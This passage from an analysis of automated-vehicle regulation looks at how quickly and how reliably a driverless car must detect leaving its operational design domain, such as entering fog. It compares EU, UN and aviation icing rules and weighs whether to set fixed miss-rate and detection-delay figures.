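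The same method would work for the example car. Suppose visibility is falling by 5 m per second as the car passes its limit of 150 m. If the monitor takes 6 seconds to detect the exit, visibility will have dropped to 120 m. The car needs 70 m to stop, so it still has a margin, assuming it can recognize obstacles as far away as the meteorological visibility. The margin is gone after 16 seconds, when visibility reaches 70 m. If visibility fell by 40 m per second, as it might at the edge of a fog bank, the margin would be gone after 2 seconds.

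The acceptable delay therefore depends on how abruptly the fog thickens. For icing, aviation regulators have defined standard clouds with set temperatures, water contents and lengths. The EU regulation has no equivalent for fog, so each manufacturer can choose how abruptly to assume it thickens.

The comparison has limits. A pilot can be part of the detection system, for example by watching for ice on a side window, but a driverless car has nobody to do this. An airplane also has to keep flying for some time after detection, whereas a car can usually stop within seconds. Still, a car that detects fog late must also operate safely for a while outside its ODD, so the principle carries over.

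### Whether to set a performance level

The table compares the rules by the evidence a manufacturer or an authority would need to produce.

| Rule | What the system must detect | Main evidence | Detection delay | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | Loss of any ODD condition, and exits in advance | Documents, spot checks, some physical tests | No figure | No figure |
| UN Regulation 157 | Reasons to hand over, and loss of sensor range | Tested sensor range, review of strategies | Before planned events, otherwise no figure | No figure |
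| UN Regulation 171 | Not every environmental condition | Tests and review, with the driver as fallback | Driver remains responsible | Driver remains responsible |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | What the safety case needs for safe operation | Safety case, three kinds of testing, monitoring in service | Mainly for the safety case | Mainly for the safety case |
| 14 CFR 25.1420 | Icing beyond the certified conditions | Analysis, supported by tests | No maximum, but its effects count | No figure |

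The EU regulation sets numbers for other hazards, such as 1.64 seconds for a vehicle that cuts in, so supporters of a numerical standard for ODD monitoring can reasonably ask why fog should be different. A common figure would give manufacturers a target and let authorities compare monitors. Otherwise, a company that spends money on a better monitor may gain no advantage in the approval process over a competitor that does not.

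A target for missed exits from the operational design domain would also be easier to test than the vehicle's overall safety. The EU regulation suggests, as an example, a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that a vehicle meets that limit, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death.

Suppose instead that the car reaches an ODD exit once every 100 hours, that one missed exit in 10,000 causes a death, and that the manufacturer allots a tenth of the permitted deaths to missed exits. The highest acceptable miss rate m follows from

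m × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

which gives 1 percent. About 300 independent exits without a miss would support that figure. At one exit per 100 hours, this takes 30,000 hours, or a month for 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day. In practice it would take longer, because cars in the same city meet the same fog and their exits are not independent.

The main objection to a fixed figure is that vehicles differ too much. At 30 km/h, a parking system that can brake at 4 m/s² stops in about 17 m, so a delay of three seconds might be harmless there but dangerous on a motorway. A single figure would also penalize a manufacturer that sets a cautious ODD limit, with a large margin beyond it, because its vehicle can tolerate a slower monitor than one whose limit lies close to the point of danger.

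Fixed limits on both misses and false alarms might also lead manufacturers to define the ODD by conditions that are easy to measure but poor indicators of danger, such as air temperature instead of grip. Requiring the same miss rate for every condition would encourage this, since no vehicle can reliably detect black ice 70 m ahead.

A better rule would require the manufacturer to declare, for every ODD attribute, the detection delay, the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the conditions in which it measured them. The manufacturer would then have to show, as in the icing rules, that the vehicle remains safe during the delay. The authority would test the declared figures, much as testers already check the sensor range under Regulation 157. Regulators would still have to agree on some common standards, such as how quickly fog thickens in a test and which instrument measures it.

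This approach would not require a good figure for every condition. For black ice on a straight road, an honest declaration might be that the example car misses nearly every patch until its tires slide. The authority would then know it was approving a car that can rarely detect this limit in advance.
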